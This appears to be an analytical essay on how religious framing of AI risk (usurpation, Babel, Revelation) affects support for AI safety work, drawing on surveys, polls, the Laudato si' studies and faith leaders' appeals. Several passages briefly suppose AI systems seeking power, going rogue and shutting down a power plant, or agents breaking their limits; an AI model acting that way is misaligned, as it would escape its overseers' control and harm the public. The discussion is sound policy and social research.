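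Geraci's comparison applies best to optimists such as Kurzweil. The Christian Century's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* also mainly criticizes AI's promoters, describing a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism. Carlsmith's argument that AI might seek power includes neither a paradise nor a guaranteed outcome. Optimists and people who worry about AI risk do overlap, though, since Bostrom, who did much to start the study of existential risk, has also written warmly about becoming posthuman.

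A stronger form of the charge concerns track records. Everyone who has predicted the end of the world by a date now past was wrong, so anyone making a new prediction should explain why it is different. Climate scientists can do this. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 closely matched what happened. AI researchers have a worse record. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most people in the field were disappointed with its progress. In the 1980s, Japan put hundreds of millions of dollars into its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 far short of its goals. On this argument, warnings about climate change deserve more trust than warnings about AI, and should take priority.

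The critics are right that there are no past AI takeovers to check a forecast against. But the argument from broken promises is weaker than it was, because AI can now do much of what those researchers promised too early. Their mistakes about timing are also little evidence about whether a capable system would be safe. The failure of every past doomsday prediction is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

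Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis. Astronomers accepted the theory because of evidence, especially the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which they detected in the 1960s. A belief's origin matters more when little else supports it. Someone who fears AI only because the story of humans losing their rule feels familiar should trust that fear less after learning where the story came from.

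### What makes a forecast different

A forecast should describe a mechanism that people can examine step by step, give probabilities that shift with the evidence, and identify how people could change the outcome. Carlsmith's argument does the first two fairly well, and several of its premises depend on how well engineers and governments respond.

Other warnings are harder to assess. In September 2026, according to Evangelicals Now, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in that decade at 10% and another at 0.1%. If humans survive the decade, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. This favours the second forecaster by only 1.11 to 1, so survival would hardly show who was right. Forecasters therefore also need to predict things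 people can check sooner, such as whether AI agents break their limits less often as training improves.

Some biblical prophecies depend on what people do. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. Anyone who judged Jonah only by the result would call him a false prophet. AI forecasters who warn of disaster could look wrong in the same way if safety work succeeds. Unless they say beforehand which measures would lower the risk, and by roughly how much, it will be very hard to tell afterwards whether the measures worked or the danger was never real.

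## Whether religious framing raises or lowers support for AI safety work

Jonah's warning saved Nineveh because the people there acted on it. A congregation that hears AI described as a usurper, a second Babel or the beast of Revelation might also act, or it might conclude that it cannot change the outcome. Researchers know little about how people respond to sermons on AI, but they know more about how beliefs about the end of the world correlate with responses to danger in general.

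### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Psychologists who studied beliefs about the end of the world used to ask mainly whether people thought it was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, suspected that this question hid important differences. Someone who expects a nuclear war and someone who expects Christ's return might both think the end is close, but they disagree about who will cause it and whether to welcome it.

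Billet and colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a 25-item questionnaire that measures five beliefs separately. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults in 2025, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. The sample included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives AI and disinformation as examples of technological risk. Participants rated how severe the risk they read about was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against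 it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the paper's three extreme actions: spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing "the current government and social order". *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from UC Irvine, Billet's university, gives further results.

| Belief | People who held it more strongly tended to |
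|---|---|
| The end is close | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | See the risk as more severe and, by Felton's account, support extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Support extreme action less |
| I have some control over it | Accept drastic government and economic intervention more readily |
| It will ultimately be good | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

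End-of-world beliefs matter a fair amount. *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) reports that five such beliefs together accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If a single belief explained 15%, its correlation with perceived risk would be about 0.39, which is large for a survey of attitudes, but the 15% here is the combined figure for all five. The article misleadingly compares these results with the less than 6% explained by political conservatism, which is a share of the variation in the end-of-world beliefs themselves, not in responses to risk.

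Surprisingly, people who looked forward to the end of the world were also more supportive of drastic measures against global dangers. This held after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Billet told DW that people who believe their actions matter, and that a utopia will follow, can cope better with distressing threats. This would explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they would support martial law to reduce it. People who expect a better world to replace this one may be less attached to its institutions, which two of the three extreme actions would suspend or destroy.

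The researchers randomly assigned which risk participants read about, but not what they believed about the end of the world, so they cannot show that those beliefs caused the responses. With five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have answered about technology, or fewer than 50 from each religious group if the groups were the same size. Those people were thinking about disinformation as well as AI.

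Support for extreme action is also a poor measure of support for safety work. Somebody could oppose martial law and spending ten per cent of US GDP, about $3 trillion a year, but still want the government to test AI models before companies release them, while somebody eager to overthrow the government might have no interest in testing. Billet extends a result about extreme measures to ordinary ones when he says in UC Irvine's release that people who see the end times as being in God's hands "may be less motivated to support policies" on human-caused risks.

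The survey also doesn't allow simple predictions about religious groups. Evangelicals believed more strongly than other Christians that the end is close and divinely caused, and they viewed it more positively. Believing the end is close and viewing it positively were each associated with more support for extreme action, while belief in divine causation was associated with less. Religious and nonreligious people differed little on whether humans could cause a catastrophe.

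### Applying the survey to usurpation, abdication and overreach

Billet and colleagues did not ask about any of the three readings, so applying their results to AI sermons is an inference. It is a large one, because their results concern beliefs people have held for years, and a sermon presents an argument they might hear only once.

Humans cause the trouble in both the overreach story, where people build the tower at Babel, and the abdication story, where they ask Samuel for a king. Listeners who accept either comparison would presumably blame AI's dangers on human decisions, a belief that was associated with taking global risks more seriously. Religious audiences already tend to think that human action matters to the fate of the species, so a preacher who stressed this would not be asking them to change their minds.

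The abdication reading might also give listeners a sense of control, because it identifies things that officials, managers and ordinary users can stop handing over. An ordinary churchgoer has much less influence over a data centre that somebody else is building. But survey participants rated their control over the end of the world, which people may feel helpless about even if they feel able to turn off a chatbot.

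A sermon on overreach at Babel could have the opposite effect if it presented an AI disaster as God's punishment for pride, because listeners might then see little point in regulating AI to prevent it. The preacher could avoid this by explaining that the builders' own machine might do the damage.

It is harder to tell whether the usurpation account raises or lowers support for safety work, because the danger comes from a machine. Petrova says the questionnaire's third belief covers any supernatural force as well as God, so a person who thought Lucifer was working through AI might answer much like a believer in prophecy. The pastor pastormiles also compares AI with Lucifer, but he blames the people who design and deploy AI systems.

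Teaching that scripture foretells AI rule is the clearest way of attributing that rule to God, and belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for extreme action. But churches that teach this usually also teach that the end is near, and that belief was associated with more support for such action. Either effect could be stronger in a particular church.

None of this measures belief in the argument from providence, which holds that God will not let AI wipe out humanity. The questionnaire covers the belief that God will bring about the end, but not the separate belief that he will prevent a premature one. The number of Christians who do less about AI because they trust God to keep humanity alive is still unknown.

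### What polls show about believers and AI

Pollsters mostly ask churchgoers what AI will do to the church. Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) found that 67% of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of other churchgoers. Respondents counted as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is their highest authority. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that concern in the same survey ranged by denomination from 64% of Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers to 48% of Methodists.

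*Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, published by Christian Daily International, reports that the polling firm Barna found this worry among Christians who still use AI. A person with this worry may be thinking of AI-generated sermons. The worry is closer to James McGrath's fear that people will revere AI than to Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI might take power.

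Polls about regulation usually cover the whole public. In a survey of 1,099 American adults by YouGov (2026), 48% wanted much more regulation of AI and 27% wanted somewhat more. Fox News found that nearly eight in ten registered voters thought federal action to regulate AI was extremely or very urgent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

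No recent poll appears to compare support for AI regulation in general among religious and nonreligious people, but the YouGov figures set a lower limit on support among religious Americans. About 29% of American adults have no religion. Even if all of them were among the 75% who want more regulation, the other 46 percentage points would have to come from the 71% who have a religion. So at least 65% of religious Americans (46 ÷ 71) want more regulation, assuming YouGov's sample has the usual religious make-up. Religious belief doesn't prevent most people from supporting regulation, though it could still raise or lower their support somewhat.

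*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about AI that can have experiences of its own, such as pain. Members of the public who were more religious were more likely to support regulating such systems now, and banning them. Among the researchers, however, those who were more religious were more likely to say that governments should encourage developing them. The survey's topic also raises the question of whether machines could have something like a soul, so people might want to ban conscious AI without being as worried about an unconscious system that nobody could stop.

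### A papal message without the pope

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested an actual religious leader's words in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws. Voters read statements about AI by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names.

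| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and benefits an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI | The US must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
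| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

In his statement, Leo asks developers to build systems that reflect justice, solidarity and a reverence for life. He does not mention God, and few people would oppose justice. The test shows that a pope's statement about AI can appeal to people who don't know he wrote it, but not whether they would have liked it more or less if they had seen his name.

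To measure the effect of religious framing, researchers would need to ask everyone about the same policy, such as letting the government halt a dangerous training run, and could randomly vary the argument for it. One group might read a secular argument about loss of control, another the same argument with the Babel story, and a third a version based on Revelation. Comparing religious and nonreligious readers would then show whether a framing persuades one group but puts off the other. Toscano and Stone used a similar method elsewhere in their survey, randomly varying a candidate's party and position on AI to see how voters reacted.

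### What happened with climate change

Researchers have studied religion and climate change for longer than religion and AI safety. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (2013), the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found in a 2007 survey that Americans who believed in Christ's Second Coming were less likely to support government action on global warming, even after controlling for party and ideology. They reasoned that people who expect the world to end have less to gain from paying now for benefits that arrive much later.

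Billet's results count against that explanation, since people in his survey who thought the end was near supported more drastic action. Barker and Bearce asked about the Second Coming, which combines a belief about the future with a belief about who controls it, so their result may have come mostly from the idea that God is in charge. Even if a short time horizon did reduce concern about climate change, it might not do so for AI. Someone who expects the world to end within 20 years can ignore sea levels in 2100, but some AI researchers are warning about the next decade.

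Later findings are mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate risk. It cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal of the world, not simply its destruction. Expecting God to repair the earth might lead people to look after it in the meantime, or to do less because they think God will repair it.

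Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*, published in June 2015, gave researchers an unusual chance to study what happens when a religious leader speaks about a global danger. Edward Maibach and colleagues reported in *The Francis Effect* (2015) that 17% of Americans, and 35% of Catholics, said the pope's position had influenced their views on global warming. But people are not very good at knowing what has influenced them, and some respondents may have wanted to sound respectful.

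In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Nan Li and colleagues (2016) compared surveys from before and after the encyclical and found polarisation instead. Hearing about the encyclical did not make the public more concerned overall. Among people who knew of it, liberals were more worried about climate change and conservatives were less worried. Conservative Catholics, whose pope and political allies disagreed, tended to consider the pope less credible on the subject.

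*Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. In this experiment, people who saw a picture of the pope before answering questions were more likely to treat climate change as a moral issue. But people can see it as a moral issue without supporting a carbon tax.

Americans had already divided by party over climate change when Francis wrote, but Leo's encyclical reached an audience less divided over AI. Toscano and Stone found that both Trump and Harris voters support holding AI companies liable for harm to children. Voters could still divide over AI, especially if they come to associate regulation with one party, and Peter Thiel's attacks on Leo and on AI regulation could encourage that. Religious leaders may persuade more people if they speak before opinion splits by party.

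### When the danger seems meant for somebody else

Research on other dangers helps explain when religion makes people more cautious. In *Religion, politics and COVID-19 risk perception among urban residents in Malawi*, some Christians said the pandemic was a sign of Christ's return. One businesswoman thought the disease attacked only the unrighteous. By that reasoning, people who believed they were righteous had no need for a mask. A preacher who taught that AI would deceive or enslave only unbelievers could make a congregation careless in the same way, even while calling AI a terrible danger.

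*Risk Perception of Natural and Human-Made Disasters*, a study of eight countries, found that highly religious people saw less risk than others in Israel but more in Sweden. It attributes part of the difference to conflict between public health measures and religious practice, which was much sharper for ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel. This is good news for AI safety, because a law on testing advanced models wouldn't close synagogues or cancel services. Rules on how churches may use chatbots might meet more resistance.

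Faith in an afterlife could also make a forecast of human extinction easier to accept. In two of the five studies in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, thoughts of symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through descendants or achievements, made such believers more resistant to the evidence. The research concerned only whether people accepted the prediction. Someone who accepts it calmly may have less desire to prevent it, so safety campaigners may be wrong to assume that people who believe in the danger will support work to prevent it.

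### What religious leaders have asked for

Some religious leaders want to stop the development of superintelligence, at least for now. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released the statement on 22 October 2025 and soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists among the signatories the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. The broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. The same article mentions a poll in which about 64% of respondents said nobody should build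 superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable.

The statement gives secular reasons, including loss of control and possible extinction. An evangelical can sign it out of a belief that God gave humans dominion, but atheists can sign it too because it doesn't require that belief. Agreement on a demand may therefore be more useful for building support than agreement on theology.

Moore and Kim also signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders at a meeting in Rome the next day. According to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the statement calls for ethical limits that protect human dignity and keep AI under human control. The EPPC (2025), a conservative policy centre in Washington whose president signed, emphasises that the statement is addressed to people of faith as well as to companies and governments.

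Five months earlier, Moore had taken a different position in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter to President Trump from evangelical and other Christian leaders. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, reports that two leaders sent it, and others have since signed it. The signers ask Trump to set up an advisory council that includes people of faith, and they oppose building smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. But they also say they do not want AI development to slow down, and they tell him, "We must win" the AI race.

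Those demands are compatible only if a country can win the race without building uncontrollable machines. If a rival might build them first, a president who believed he had to win would have a reason to build them too. The October statement is clearer because it puts a condition on building superintelligence at all.

The letter also claims that Trump leads by "Divine Providence" and applies to him the phrase "such a time as this", from Mordecai's plea to Esther. As in that story, trust in God is presented as a reason for a person in power to act. Doug Clay, who signed the letter, heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination that teaches that Christ could return at any time. His signature is only one example, but it shows that someone who expects this can still ask a government to keep AI under control.

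Denominations have been less specific. In June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that asked government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care. It urged Christians to approach the technology with hope about God's future, without embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. Juicy Ecumenism's *AI* (2025) describes a six-part magazine series on digital life from the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod and a 2024 report by officials of the Presbyterian Church (USA). The Presbyterian report has little on AI but discusses the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Applied to advanced AI, that principle would support considerable restraint.

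Safety campaigners have helped organise some of this activity. Besides hosting the letter to Trump, the Future of Life Institute supports a project to teach pastors and imams about AI's risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* recruits clergy by comparing their duty to that of Ezekiel's watchman, though joining the Alliance's coalition does not commit them to a policy. The leaders who respond may be sincere, but their signatures are weak evidence of their congregations' views.

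### Loss of control, children and jobs

Many of religious leaders' goals for AI policy have little to do with loss of control. Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, found them worrying about teenagers who confide in AI companions, workers who lose their jobs, and an industry that seems to care more about speed than about people. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, fears that young people who turn to an AI friend in a crisis will become increasingly isolated. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) presents dignity as complementary to innovation, and the Trump administration has made innovation a priority for the G20.

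| Appeal | On loss of control | On jobs, children or dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Opposes uncontrollable machines but wants to win the race | Warns about a world where work is unnecessary |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public agrees | Lists economic obsolescence and lost dignity among its concerns |
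| Rome joint statement, October 2025 | AI must remain under human control | Protect dignity and prevent harm |
| Letter to Congress from 43 faith leaders, November 2025 | Would protect any state laws on the subject | Would protect any state laws on the subject |
| Appeal to the House from a coalition including the National Association of Evangelicals, 2025 | No direct demand | Rein in AI chatbots |

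Counting all five appeals as support for preventing an AI takeover would overstate that support. A law could succeed in keeping children away from romantic chatbots without doing anything about an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Legislators also have limited time, and a bill about children is much easier to explain than one about training runs.

These causes can still help each other. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 70% of voters would penalise a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% would penalise one whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. A strong liability law could cover both cases. Chris MacKenzie, of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress who are guided by faith. Michael Toscano helps run a network of religious leaders and policy writers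 that contributed to the text of Hawley's bill on AI companions. Those relationships would help anyone who later wanted a law on superintelligence.

Whether protecting jobs helps people keep control also depends on which danger they have in mind. If AI seizes power, saving jobs makes little difference. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions are accountable to people partly because they depend on people's labour, so if the danger is gradual disempowerment, protecting work would also protect some of people's power. Michael Baggot, a priest and professor in Rome, told Chow that work matters because people grow through it and form communities around it. He was talking about human fulfilment, and he could support a policy that reduced the risk of gradual disempowerment without accepting any theory of AI risk. Paying displaced workers an income would not satisfy him or Kulveit and colleagues.

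### The Evangelicals Now panel

Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and thinkers about the AI warnings of September 2026, and they disagreed about how serious the danger was. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was cynical about AI companies that had suddenly begun calling for caution just as their investments looked shaky. But he noted that people outside those companies had been urging caution for years, and accepted that AI "potentially endangers much". John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction "seems overblown", but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Watts rejected the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. David Wilkinson and Mike Jackson compared AI with Babel. They all agreed that simply rejecting AI is not the answer.

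Merrifield and Wyatt share a religion, so their disagreements must come largely from elsewhere. Merrifield is concerned with whether company bosses mean what they say, and Wyatt with what AI agents can do. Better evidence about the companies and their systems might settle these points, but a different reading of Genesis would not.

Merrifield and Wyatt could both support some AI safety measures without believing that AI will end human rule. If Merrifield is right to distrust the companies, governments have more reason to send in outside inspectors instead of relying on their promises. If Wyatt is right that the most likely disaster is an attack on computer systems, the same inspectors should check how well AI agents stay within their limits and how easily criminals could use them.
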